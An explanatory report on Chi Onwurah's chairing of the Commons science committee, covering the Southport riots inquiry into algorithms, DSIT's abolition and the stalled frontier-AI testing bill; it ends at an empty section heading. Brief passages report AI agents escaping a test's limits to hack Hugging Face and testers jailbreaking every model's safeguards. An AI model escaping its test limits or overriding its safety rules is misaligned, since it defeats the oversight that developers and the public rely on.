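# Chi Onwurah on AI regulation as chair of the Commons science committee

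## Her career, her early arguments about algorithms, and her committee's powers

Dame Chi Onwurah (born 1965) is a British Labour politician and former electrical engineer. She has represented Newcastle upon Tyne in the House of Commons since 2010 and has chaired the Commons committee on science and technology since 11 September 2024. The committee was called the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee until September 2026. As chair she has pressed ministers and technology companies on social media algorithms, the testing of advanced AI, personal data, copyright and Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers. She is not a minister, and her committee cannot make law.

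### From telecoms to the Commons

Onwurah's mother came from Newcastle and her father from Nigeria, where the family moved in 1965. Two years later, war and famine in Biafra drove her mother back to Tyneside with the children. In *Science should be for everyone*, a PoliticsHome article she wrote after becoming chair, Onwurah recalls deciding at nine to be a scientist, then hearing in the playground that girls could not do maths, and her maths teacher laughing at the idea.

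Onwurah graduated in electrical engineering from Imperial College London in 1987 and spent 17 years in the private sector, designing and building telecoms systems in several countries. She told MPs in 2024 that this work included Nigeria's first mobile phone network. She also took an MBA in Manchester, then became head of telecoms technology at Ofcom, the communications regulator, where she focused on broadband. Ofcom now enforces the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law on illegal content and content harmful to children, so part of her work as chair has concerned her former employer.

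She won Newcastle upon Tyne Central for Labour in 2010 with a majority of 7,466. She has said she was then the only chartered engineer in the House. Boundary changes abolished the seat in 2024, and she won its successor, Newcastle upon Tyne Central and West, by 11,060 votes.

Labour was in opposition for Onwurah's first fourteen years in Parliament, and for nearly all of that time she was a shadow minister, an opposition MP who follows a particular minister's work and speaks for the party on it. She covered innovation and science from 2010 to 2013, then the Cabinet Office until 2015, including cyber security and open government. She covered culture and the digital economy in 2015 and 2016. Under Jeremy Corbyn, she covered industrial strategy, science and innovation from 2016 to 2020. Keir Starmer then gave her science, research and digital, which she kept until the 2024 election.

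### Who builds the technology

Onwurah has campaigned for more diversity in computing and engineering throughout her time in Parliament, according to a biography by POST, Parliament's science advice office. In February 2014 she secured a Commons debate on shops marketing toys separately to girls and boys. She told MPs that she had worked as an engineer on three continents, always in rooms that were mostly or entirely male, but that it was in a toy shop that she felt "I am really experiencing gender segregation". That April she made the economic case, saying that the share of women on engineering degree courses had fallen from 12% to 8% in the thirty years since she began her own, and that Britain had the lowest proportion of women among professional engineers in Europe. She argued that toys mattered because they influenced who would be doing which jobs ten or fifteen years later.

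The make-up of the profession is also relevant to algorithmic bias, which means errors in a system's output that consistently harm one group more than another. Suppose a company trains software to sort job applications using records of past applications, in which managers mostly chose men. The software learns which features went with a job offer. Some of those features, such as a particular sport or school, are more common among men, so the software gives women lower scores even if the records never mention anyone's sex. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

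People who link biased software to a lack of diversity among its developers argue that engineers try products out on themselves and their colleagues, so a fault that affects only other people goes unnoticed until after release. But in the hiring example the fault lies in the records. A mixed team working from the same records could build the same software, and an all-male team would find the problem quickly if it compared the scores of equally qualified men and women. On this view, a regulator should require tests on each group and leave developers' recruitment alone. The objection is strong, but it doesn't entirely defeat the workforce argument, because somebody has to decide which groups to compare, and a team of similar people may overlook some.

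As chair, Onwurah continued to raise workforce diversity and linked it to public trust. In PoliticsHome she cited 2022 research in which 8% of 14-to-18-year-olds in the UK could think of a scientist who looked like them, and 12% of young people thought scientists represented their views and values. She wrote that her constituents were too often irritated by technology or afraid of it, and saw science as something done elsewhere to benefit billionaires. The survey supports her point about the distance between scientists and the public, but it isn't evidence that a more varied workforce writes fairer software.

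### Her election as chair and her agenda

After Labour won the July 2024 election, Starmer passed Onwurah over for a post in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry then responsible for AI policy, and chose Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. Onwurah had shadowed the science brief for eleven of Labour's fourteen years in opposition, according to Times Higher Education's *Spurned ex-shadow minister takes science select committee role* (2024).

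She stood for chair of the committee instead. Under a system dating from 2010, the parties divide the chairs of Commons committees among themselves and the whole House then elects each chair by secret ballot, according to the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament. This chair went to Labour, and on 11 September Onwurah beat fellow Labour MP Dawn Butler by 377 votes to 183. UK Parliament's records show that Onwurah had been an ordinary member of the committee for ten weeks in 2020, and that Butler replaced her after Onwurah returned to the front bench.

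In her pitch to MPs, Onwurah emphasised scrutiny more than policy, promising "an engineer's focus on impartial, objective scrutiny" and a relentless concern with accountability and delivery. In her nomination statement, she also called for closer links between science, innovation and growth, and for attention to neglected areas such as diversity in science and engineering and whether researchers can reproduce one another's results.

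Onwurah added AI to her agenda after she was elected. The new government had just moved several data and digital bodies into DSIT, which brought them within the committee's remit. She said this allowed her to ask what ethical framework should govern the digital world, how Britain should embrace the possibilities of AI, and whether the state was equipped for digital government. She did not yet say what the framework should contain.

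In December 2024 the committee also invited the public to suggest subjects. It received more than 300 responses, and AI, health systems and technical skills were recurring themes. The committee published the results nearly two years later, in *What should MPs put under the microscope?* (2026), and credited the submissions with shaping its work on online harms and prompting an inquiry into low-energy computing.

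### What a select committee can do

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that takes evidence, questions ministers and publishes recommendations. In principle, each government department has had its own Commons committee since 1979. For most of Onwurah's time as chair, her committee's job was to examine DSIT's spending, administration and policy, as Beyond the Vote's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee* sets out, and to check that ministers in every department relied on sound scientific evidence.

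An inquiry usually begins with a call for written evidence. The members then question witnesses in public. They can summon people and documents, but the Commons has little practical means of punishing a private witness who refuses to come. Ministers attend by convention. The committee then publishes a report, and the government has two months to respond. This deadline is printed at the top of reports such as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), on digital government.

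The committee can put evidence on the public record and oblige the government to respond to its recommendations with reasons, though ministers are free to reject every one. It cannot change the law, fine a company or instruct a regulator.

A report carries weight because the members have agreed its text. In November 2026, seven of the committee's eleven members, including Onwurah, were Labour MPs, two were Conservatives and two were Liberal Democrats. A report critical of the Labour government therefore needs support from Labour members. The chair can write letters and articles or comment to the press without a vote by the committee.

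Her letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September 2026 is an example. That July, AI agents made by the American company OpenAI had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked Narayan whether AI developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether he was considering statutory requirements. She signed as chair and asked for an answer within two weeks. The question shows what she was considering, but it did not commit her colleagues to supporting a new law.

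News reports often blur the difference between the chair's views and the committee's. When Onwurah wrote to three cabinet ministers in August 2026, Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) presented the letter as the committee's, but Parliament lists it as correspondence from the chair. Onwurah had encouraged the wider reading by writing of a matter that "concerns both my committee and the thousands of civil servants affected". How much a chair speaks alone depends partly on temperament. The political scientist Marc Geddes, whose research the Hansard Society cites, distinguishes "catalysts", who work through their colleagues to influence policy, from "chieftains", who set their own priorities and aim at the media. Onwurah promised MPs an inclusive committee in 2024, as a catalyst would, but she has also commented freely in her own name.

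### How Britain governs AI

Britain has no general AI law. Under its policy of regulation at the point of use, each sector's existing regulator oversees the AI used in that sector. The regulator of medicines and medical devices oversees software that reads medical scans, and the financial regulators oversee a bank's use of AI to decide on loans. If either system handles personal data, the data protection regulator also has a role.

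Regulating AI by sector is attractive because each regulator already knows its field and the harms that matter there. It is harder with general-purpose models, which one company may build and thousands of others may use in every sector. A flaw in such a model isn't specific to any sector, and the model is already on the market by the time a sectoral regulator encounters the flaw. Labour promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models.

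The AI Security Institute examines those models directly. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, often before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that staff have found dozens of vulnerabilities this way and that ten other countries have set up similar organisations. The institute also measures how fast capabilities grow. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the Commons that the institute had found that the length of cyber tasks the models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, with the most recent models well ahead of that trend.

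The institute is not a regulator. It has "no legal power to compel companies to share models", as Cavanaugh and Camilleri write, and depends on the developers' goodwill. Another Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reached the same conclusion in November 2026. Its *Guardrails for growth* lists the lack of statutory powers over access to models as one of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, along with the lack of a "power to stop".

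### The end of DSIT

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and immediately announced that he would abolish DSIT. The government set out the new arrangement on 22 July in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office. A new AI Taskforce, supported by a prime ministerial adviser, would drive the overall strategy from the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

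Online safety and the Government Digital Service, which runs the state's digital platforms, moved from the old department to an expanded Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Science and innovation joined business and trade in a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, as did the Sovereign AI Unit, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Narayan became AI minister in both that department and the Cabinet Office, with the right to attend Cabinet, Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to 'rewire government' on first day* (2026) reported.

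The government argued that technology is not a separate sector of the economy and should be placed where it can do most for industry, culture and public services. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, objected that a reorganisation like this takes twelve months, long enough for "three generations of frontier AI models". Ruth Anderson, answering for the government, said Narayan's place at the Cabinet table would make sure that ministers there took account of such issues.

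Onwurah's complaint resembled Tarassenko's. She said that splitting DSIT's work three ways risked fragmenting it and overloading departments that "may lack capacity to give them the attention they need". Trendall (2026) reports in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* that she also said the split would take time and resources from policy work in fast-moving fields. She objected more to the execution than to the principle, telling reporters that the idea of embedding these subjects across government "has merit" (Markson, 2026, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*).

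*Rewiring the state*, which her committee published seven weeks before the announcement, found that the transfer of the Government Digital Service into DSIT in July 2024 caused operational delays. Together with shifting priorities, these delays had "hamstrung" the government's plans for digital services. The finding supports her warning about lost time, but it is a weaker defence of DSIT itself, because the committee said in the same report that the Cabinet Office should have housed the digital centre all along. The committee did not recommend a move back, which its members thought unrealistic so late in the parliament. Burnham's plan put the use of AI across the civil service under the Cabinet Office but sent the Government Digital Service to the culture department, which surprised many onlookers.

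In her letter of 3 August to the three secretaries of state, Onwurah asked them to confirm by 21 August where each DSIT team would go and when, and whether online safety and digital infrastructure would still have dedicated ministers. The committee's page on the *Machinery of government changes* (2026) dates the ministers' joint reply to 8 September. A week later the committee questioned six witnesses on DSIT's abolition, including Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, and Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government.

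By then the committee's own position was changing. A committee is not automatically abolished with its department, but in practice the government decides what happens to it, as the Hansard Society explains in its guide to such changes. Onwurah had received assurances that her committee's work would continue, and it did, but with a narrower remit. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that the Commons was due to amend its standing orders on 14 September 2026. The committee would become the Science and Technology Committee, and its formal remit would cover only the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. The committee had the same remit before DSIT was created in 2023. By mid-October it was publishing under the new name.

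Other committees are therefore formally responsible for examining the departments that now run AI policy and online safety. On 13 October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, led by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, opened a long-term inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance. It heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from representatives of both companies and of Meta and Google DeepMind, and then from officials and the AI Security Institute.

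## Social media algorithms, misinformation and online harms

In November 2024, two months after Onwurah became chair, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into social media and that summer's riots. On 29 July Axel Rudakubana had murdered three girls and injured ten other people at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. False claims about his identity spread online within hours, and over the following days rioters across the UK attacked mosques and migrants. The committee published its conclusions on 11 July 2025 in *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*.

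### Amplification and the Southport rumours

A recommendation algorithm is software that chooses and ranks what each user sees, and the extra reach it gives a piece of content is called amplification. Wifredo Fernández, who handles government affairs for X (formerly Twitter), described X's algorithm to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He said users publish about 500 million posts a day, from which the software picks some 1,500 that may interest each user, based on the accounts and communities that person engages with. It then ranks them by relevance and filters out some, including posts that X has penalised for hateful conduct. TikTok's algorithm gives less weight to whom a person follows. If someone watches a video for a long time or shares it, the software finds other users who liked it and shows that person more of what those users liked.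 Both systems can show a post to millions of people who have never heard of its author.

Whether a post may be online at all is a separate question, and the Online Safety Act requires platforms to act on illegal content. Some posts in the summer of 2024, such as explicit calls for violence, were plainly illegal, but most posts repeating the central rumour, that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker, were not. The Act made it an offence to send a message the sender knows to be false, intending to cause harm, so a person who repeats a rumour in good faith doesn't commit it. Police arrested one X user under this provision but lacked the evidence to charge them.

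The committee cited several figures that measure the rumour's reach in different ways. The researcher Marc Owen Jones found that false or unfounded claims about the attacker received 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August. An impression is one display of a post, so one person can account for many. The committee also gave a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people for the false name that circulated. That figure, about 25 times the UK's population, is the total number of followers of the accounts and pages where the name appeared, whether or not those followers saw it. According to the same analysis, people saw the name 420,000 times.

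None of these totals separates what the algorithms spread from what users shared themselves. Better evidence of amplification is that the false name appeared in X's "Trending in the UK" list and TikTok's "Others searched for" suggestions, both of which are filled by the companies' own software.

### The committee's argument

The committee began with advertising, which it said supplies about 98% of Meta's revenue, 77% of TikTok's and 68% of X's. The longer people stay on a platform, the more adverts they see, so the company gains by showing them whatever holds their attention, whether or not it is true. For the riots themselves, the committee relied on the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which estimated that a handful of right-wing figures drew 38.9 million advert views on X in the week after the attack, worth perhaps £27,976 a day. X's revenue averages about $8 million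 a day, on a figure Onwurah quoted, so the estimate illustrates the incentive but doesn't show that the riots made X much money.

The committee then argued that algorithms built to maximise engagement spread false and harmful material. Karen Middleton, an academic who studies digital advertising, told MPs that such algorithms favour sensational and emotional content. Outside researchers mostly have to infer how the algorithms work from what they display. X had published part of its code in 2023, and Meta and TikTok sent some explanatory material, but the committee said that no major platform gave it a detailed, up-to-date account. The committee accepted that this secrecy, and the difficulty of proving that a recommendation caused a harm, left the extent of amplification unclear. It still concluded, on what it called overwhelming evidence, that online activity including amplification had played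 a key part in the violence, though the evidence is stronger for online activity as a whole than for the role of algorithms.

The Online Safety Act took six years to go from green paper to law, and during that time the Conservative government removed provisions on legal material that might harm adults. Onwurah was a shadow science minister when the Act passed in 2023. Mark Bunting of Ofcom confirmed to her committee that the Act did not cover this kind of misinformation. Baroness Jones, then the online safety minister, maintained that the Act would have made a "material" difference in 2024, because Ofcom could have insisted that platforms take down illegal posts. The committee replied that full enforcement would have made little difference to the spread of the misleading content. Both can be right, since Jones was talking about incitement and the committee about the rumour. But calls to violence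 also circulated, and removing them sooner might have helped more than the committee suggested.

The MPs set out five principles for regulation: public safety, free and safe expression, responsibility, user control and transparency. Their main recommendation on amplification was that the government should compel platforms to demote content that fact-checkers have found misleading and that could do significant harm. Platforms would also have to assess and report on the risks of content that is legal but harmful.

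The committee wanted independent researchers to have full access to the algorithms. If they found significant harm, the company responsible would have to publish its plan to address it or face a penalty of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. Users would gain a "right to reset", a prominent control on the main feed that deleted everything the recommendation algorithm had stored about them. The committee also called for a law on generative AI platforms, permanent labels on AI-generated media and, as the law firm Wiggin noted in *Social Media, Misinformation and Harmful Algorithms*, a new body to regulate digital advertising.

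### What the companies conceded

On 25 February 2025, the committee questioned Fernández, Chris Yiu of Meta and Ali Law of TikTok. Google gave evidence separately. The committee had also invited Elon Musk, X's owner, who did not formally reply. Onwurah opened by asking whether technology companies had a responsibility to be transparent and accountable before Parliament. All three agreed about transparency. She told them she had meant accountability to Parliament and took their answers to mean that, and the committee later said in its report that the companies had accepted this responsibility.

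She next asked whether they had profited from the riots. Fernández said that advertisers often pause during such events and that he "wouldn't say that we profited from that moment". Law said that TikTok had not profited. Yiu gave a categorical no, but he was answering a different question, whether Meta wanted such content on its platforms. Onwurah cited the companies' revenues and market values and argued that firms funded by advertising must earn more when activity rises. "You may not have wanted to, but you must have done so," she told Yiu. Her inference is reasonable for platforms in general, but it could be wrong about X if advertisers paused, as Fernández suggested. She asked X for the figures, which could have settled the matter. According to the committee, X declined, calling them sensitive business information.

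Law made the clearest admission, saying that TikTok should have acted more quickly on the false name in its search suggestions and that its staff had concentrated on videos. The name appeared because TikTok generates suggestions automatically from what people are searching for. TikTok learned of it on 30 July, removed the suggestion that evening and blocked the search result the next day. Onwurah asked whether TikTok would change the algorithm behind the suggestions or only respond faster. Law said the lessons were about the speed of moderation, and that an algorithm that completes people's searches isn't necessarily harmful. The committee, by contrast, argues that the design itself needs regulating.

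Onwurah drew on her engineering background when questioning X. She said the company's network model had a billion nodes and its algorithm ran five billion times a day, which suggested to her that X was building a "digital twin" of each user to target content. She argued that a company that knew so much about its users must bear responsibility for the misinformation it targeted at them. Fernández answered, "Yes, and that was why we created community notes." Onwurah returned to the idea of digital twins in her Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill of September 2026.

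Community notes are corrections written by volunteers, which X displays only when contributors who have usually disagreed agree that they are helpful. Fernández said that a note stops a post from earning money and that research had found people share posts with notes 50% to 61% less. He also told the MPs that a note does not directly affect a post's reach. The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined 1,060 posts by five prominent accounts during the unrest and found notes on 0.1% of them, or about one post.

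### Other causes of the riots

The companies put less weight on the role of their software. Yiu and Law said that the facts had been hard to establish in the first hours, and Law added that people had organised elsewhere before bringing material to TikTok. There is support for both points. Legal restrictions limited what police could publish about the suspect, and the Commons Home Affairs Committee concluded that the lack of information created a vacuum in which misinformation grew. Rioters also coordinated in closed groups on Telegram and WhatsApp, where members pass messages to one another directly. Ravishaan Muthiah of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants asked whether anyone would have blamed the pigeons when pigeons carried messages. But the trending lists, unlike pigeons, did something close to choosing which messages to copy and send to strangers.

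The companies also argued that they have no incentive to spread harmful content because it drives advertisers away. This is partly true. Ofcom told the committee that chasing engagement can reduce a service's revenue in the long run. A group of large advertisers, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, reported that the share of adverts inadvertently supporting harmful or illegal content fell from 6.1% in 2020 to 1.7% in 2023. The group closed in 2024 after Musk began legal action.

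However, advertisers cannot avoid a site if they don't know their adverts appear there, and computers buy and sell most digital advertising automatically. A British advertisers' association told MPs that the average campaign involves 9,000 websites. Channel3Now, a site posing as a news channel, published the false name alongside genuine police statements on the day of the attack. Within an hour, 270 X accounts had mentioned the name. CheckMyAds, which investigates the advertising trade, thought Google had probably helped the site earn money from the article. Google said it cut the site off two days later, but the committee could not get Google to say how much it or the site had earned.

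### The free-expression objection

The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch warned in its *Science Innovation and Tech Committee submission on algorithms and misinformation* (2025) that laws against misinformation would probably have grave consequences for free speech and would be open to political exploitation. The Free Speech Union told the inquiry that its questions assumed far more harm than anyone had demonstrated. It called the concern a "moral panic" and preferred counterspeech, digital literacy and transparency.

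The committee tried to answer the free-speech objection by asking for false posts to be demoted instead of deleted. A demoted post stays online and can still be found, so demotion restricts speech less than a ban. But somebody still has to decide what is false, and that takes time. Police did not say that the name circulating for the Southport attacker was wrong until the day after the attack, so a duty limited to fact-checked content would have applied only after the rumour had spread for a day.

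TikTok has since described a faster method. Law explained in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the company takes a video out of its main feed while fact-checkers examine it, and keeps it out if they cannot reach a verdict. This closes the gap, but true claims that have not yet been verified also lose their audience, and a private company decides which claims to send to fact-checkers. The committee had said that neither governments nor companies should be arbiters of truth. It had also extended its demotion proposal to content that merely "cites unreliable sources", which makes the objection harder to answer.

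The right to reset avoids most of this, because each user decides whether to use it. Meta and TikTok already offered reset tools in 2025, though the committee noted that they can be difficult to find. A reset would have done little to stop the Southport rumour from spreading, since a trending list shows the same rumour to people with different viewing histories.

### The government's reply

The committee published the government's and Ofcom's responses on 17 October 2025 as its *3rd Special Report* (2025). The government and Ofcom agreed with many of the committee's conclusions but refused most of the action it wanted. Both rejected wider legal duties on misinformation, algorithms and online advertising, as MLex's *UK government, online regulator reject call for tougher rules for algorithms* (2025) reported, and said existing powers were enough. According to UKTN's *Government is leaving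 the public exposed to digital misinformation crisis* (2025), ministers argued that the Online Safety Act already covered the worst misinformation, which they said was the kind that affects children, and that they had to be careful not to damage free expression.

Ministers accepted that there was a problem with advertising and promised to keep it "under review". According to Wiggin, they were cautious because they did not want new measures to unduly undermine the value that advertising brings to the creative industries and other businesses. Ministers also declined to legislate for generative AI, saying the Act already covered it, and pointed to the work of Ofcom and the AI Security Institute.

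Onwurah asked why a government that agreed with most of the committee's conclusions had stopped short of its recommendations. She told the press that ministers seemed "complacent" and that it was "only a matter of time" before the riots were repeated, according to PoliticsHome's *There'll Be More Southport-Style Riots If Government Doesn't Tackle Misinformation, Committee Warns*. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the government's reply a missed opportunity, though the committee's proposals would have given fact-checkers a larger role.

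### AI chatbots

The government's weakest answer was on generative AI. Ofcom had told the committee that the Act covers an AI service if its users can share content with one another, if it searches more than one website or if it produces pornography. A chatbot that only converses with one person at a time would seem to meet none of these conditions. Ofcom described the legal position of chatbots as "not entirely clear", but Jones insisted that the Act covered generative AI because Parliament had made it technology-neutral. Onwurah said after the government's reply that the committee was not convinced.

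In a Commons debate on the Crime and Policing Bill in April 2026, Onwurah said the committee had heard "extensive and at times horrific evidence" of harm from chatbots, including encouragement to suicide. She welcomed a House of Lords amendment that would give ministers the power to amend the Online Safety Act, according to Westminster Brief's *Dame Chi Onwurah*, an archive of her speeches. Ministers had maintained six months earlier that the existing Act was enough, so the amendment went some way towards the committee's position. It was narrower than the committee's proposal, which would have put specific duties on AI companies, including risk assessments for Ofcom and safeguards for children.

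### Children, advertising and the Belfast riots

The committee recalled the four companies on 24 March 2026 for a follow-up inquiry. Onwurah asked whether anything had improved. Rebecca Stimson of Meta mentioned a trial of community notes in the United States, and Onwurah pointed out that this did not protect the British public. She then asked each company whether its platform carried more or less misinformation than a year before, but none gave a figure.

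Law said that TikTok had found 99.3% of the content it removed before any user reported it. That figure doesn't measure how much TikTok missed. Onwurah raised the same point with Stimson: "You say finding them; I am asking how much is actually on your platform." She was also unimpressed that only about 1,000 researchers worldwide were using TikTok's data service, when the platform has 30 million users in Britain alone. X had gone further by publishing the code of its overhauled recommendation algorithm, which Fernández invited outsiders to examine.

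By then the committee was giving more attention to children. In 2025 it had promised to study how the online world affects developing brains. Beyond the Vote lists an inquiry into age restrictions from February 2026 and another into neuroscience and digital childhoods from March. In an April debate on the second subject, Onwurah compared digital technology to the electricity that powers a kettle, a basic part of British life.

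After hearing evidence on age restrictions, Onwurah wrote to the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and to Kanishka Narayan. She said that responsibility for preventing harm should not rest on children or parents alone and called for stronger enforcement of existing age limits, according to Digital Watch's *UK committee urges stronger online safety protections*. The committee also asked ministers to return to its 2025 recommendations and legislate in the new parliamentary session. The Commons Education Committee went further, calling for a statutory ban on social media for children, as Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) reported.

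When a minister made a statement on 15 June about a social media ban for under-16s, Onwurah said that British children had been subjected to "a malign mass experiment designed purely to optimise corporate profits". She called the resulting harms horrifying "though largely unmeasured". The committee had described strong and consistent evidence that social media significantly harms individuals, but only a growing body of evidence of correlation for its wider effects on society. Its neuroscience inquiry was still under way when the minister spoke.

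Onwurah increasingly traced these problems to engagement-driven advertising. On 20 May she told the Commons that it was the "original sin" behind many digital harms and had given platforms their reason to hook young people on infinite scrolling. Advertising explains much of the problem, but platforms can also make money from attention in other ways. X sells subscriptions that push a user's replies higher up, and its most expensive tier has no adverts in the main feed. A new advertising regulator would not cover those subscriptions.

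On 1 July 2026, almost a year after the committee's report, Onwurah told ministers that it was "truly distressing and disturbing" to see misinformation play such a role in riots in Belfast. The exchange concerned a crisis response protocol, a set of steps for platforms to follow in an emergency. Ofcom had announced in December 2024 that it would consult on one, and the committee had asked for the protocol to deal directly with misinformation.

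## Testing advanced AI: the promised law and the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute can examine a new model only if the company that built it agrees. Each company currently decides which models to share, how long before release to share them, how much of the system the testers may see, and what to do about any faults they find. Onwurah's argument about advanced AI depends on the difference between this voluntary arrangement and a legal duty to submit models for testing.

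A law could settle these points in advance and penalise a company that refused. But a law that only required developers to give the institute a month to test every new model would still let them release one with known faults. To prevent that, it would also have to give somebody the power to block a release.

While companies cooperate, voluntary testing looks much like compulsory testing from outside. But a company that expects a bad result or is racing a rival has a reason to withhold its model, and without a law it can.

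### The promised bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. That October, DSIT described its plan as "highly targeted legislation", according to Cooke's *Ministers in AI 'arms race' with criminals and rogue states*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November that the law would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and put the institute at arm's length from ministers. The law would have left other uses of AI to existing regulators.

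Ministers had expected to publish the bill before Christmas 2024. In February 2025 Labour sources told the Guardian that it would not appear before the summer, because the government wanted to align itself with the Trump administration. By June ministers were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, but they had still not introduced one by December 2026. Broadening the bill made a quick law less likely, since the testing clauses now had to wait for AI developers and the creative industries to settle a dispute that had little to do with testing.

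### Two years of questions

In early comments on AI as chair, Onwurah told Cooke in October 2024, "We're clearly in an arms race with the criminals using AI." She said Britain was not yet in a position to understand what the technology could do, but she also called it transformative and able to improve people's lives.

Kyle appeared before her committee on 3 December 2024. According to the transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), she asked him what MPs should hold him to account for in six months' time. He named research that served national priorities, the digital transformation of government and technology that empowered citizens. He did not include the AI bill, which he had described in public a month earlier. Later in the session he said that regulation in Britain could be too burdensome and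 was driving innovators away.

In February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. In the Commons on 12 February, Onwurah told Kyle that the refusal might concern the public, since the declaration sought to make AI open, ethical, safe and trustworthy, and asked him to explain the government's worries about global governance and national security. Kyle listed four other agreements that Britain had joined that week and said that national security had prevented it from signing the main one, but he did not say what the security problem was (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2025).

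Two days later Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on freedom of speech.

During 2025 Onwurah told the Guardian that ministers should bring the AI bill forward, and suggested that they were holding it back to please the Trump administration. The newspaper's sources had said much the same in February, and Britain's refusal to sign the Paris AI summit declaration is consistent with that explanation. But ministers never gave this as their reason, and they also feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies, regardless of the US position.

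Onwurah explained more of her reasoning in a Westminster Hall debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP and fellow engineer, opened the debate by calling for an AI bill and warning that AI might escape human control. Onwurah said that British law already applied to AI, and that the question was whether AI needed new regulation of its own. She compared AI with the internet, which she said Britain had left unregulated to support innovation. She declared an interest, having worked at Ofcom at the time. She said that large companies had since taken over much of the internet, and that it lacked the diversity and safety people might want.

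The comparison is a good answer to ministers who worry about growth, because it suggests that leaving a technology unregulated can also reduce innovation. It is less useful as an argument for testing, because safety tests on frontier models would not stop a few companies from dominating the market, and the largest companies can most easily afford to comply.

Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces the debate, in which Onwurah also described a committee hearing the week before with Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor. Onwurah said Kendall had assured the committee that she would legislate where there was a need, "although she did not commit to an AI Bill", and that the committee would hold her to that assurance. When Mohamed suggested a dedicated select committee for AI, Onwurah replied that every select committee was already looking at the subject.

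### Looking for the gaps

Kendall's assurance depended on somebody finding out where the law fell short. On 25 February 2026, Onwurah was a guest at the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, as it questioned Kanishka Narayan. She reminded him that the previous science committee had asked in 2023 for an analysis of gaps in AI regulation, and asked whether the government had completed it (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, transcript, 2026).

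Narayan said he had not seen a single analysis of that kind. The government looked at particular harms instead. In online safety, it had found a possible gap over chatbots and sought powers to close it. Onwurah asked for examples outside online safety. Narayan described regular reviews and conversations with civil society groups but gave none. She then asked whether every regulator had looked for gaps in its own field. Narayan could not speak for regulators outside his department but offered to try to write to her about them. He agreed when she suggested that he was confident about gaps within DSIT's remit but not elsewhere.

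The exchange exposed a weakness in regulation at the point of use, because the AI minister did not know whether every regulator had checked its own sector. The government could not show that there were no large gaps, though the exchange did not prove that there were any.

Another member, the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti, asked which regulators could block an AI system before anyone used it. Narayan mentioned the legal conditions on automated decision-making. He said most other regimes judged compliance after release, while the institute assessed models beforehand. The institute therefore does much of the government's pre-release assessment, but it has no power to block a system.

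Onwurah finished by asking about the institute. She said that, in a December 2025 report, its testers had overcome the safeguards of every system by jailbreaking, which means finding inputs that make a model ignore its safety rules. She asked whether Narayan was confident that Britain could deal with frontier AI, whether the government would put the institute on a statutory footing, and why it had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name.

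Narayan said he would never be complacent, but the institute's expertise gave him some assurance. On whether the institute should have a statutory footing, he said its access to models before release was unparalleled and that he had seen "no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform". He promised to keep the matter under review. He said the new name reflected AI's growing implications for national security and had probably helped the institute recruit.

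His point about access is the best argument for the present system, but it concerns only models that companies have chosen to share, so it can't show how the institute would fare with a company that refused. Onwurah asked why the institute's name had changed but did not criticise the change. The new name bears on her older concern with algorithmic bias, because an institute devoted to national security leaves discrimination to the equality and data protection regulators. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published that September, called the law in this area "patchy and confused" and said that no single body coordinated it. It argued that responsibility for preventing harm should rest with those best able to prevent it, and that developers could pass too much liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Onwurah was not a member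 of that committee.

Kendall returned to the science committee on 8 July 2026, two weeks before the government published its plan for breaking up DSIT. Onwurah asked her to name her most significant achievements. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), Kendall named investment in British AI companies and hardware, the social media ban for under-16s and her work for women in science and technology, but not legislation on frontier models. She called AI "the most powerful technology of our lifetime" and said she wanted it to work for everyone, not for "a powerful, unaccountable few".

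### The letter of 4 September 2026

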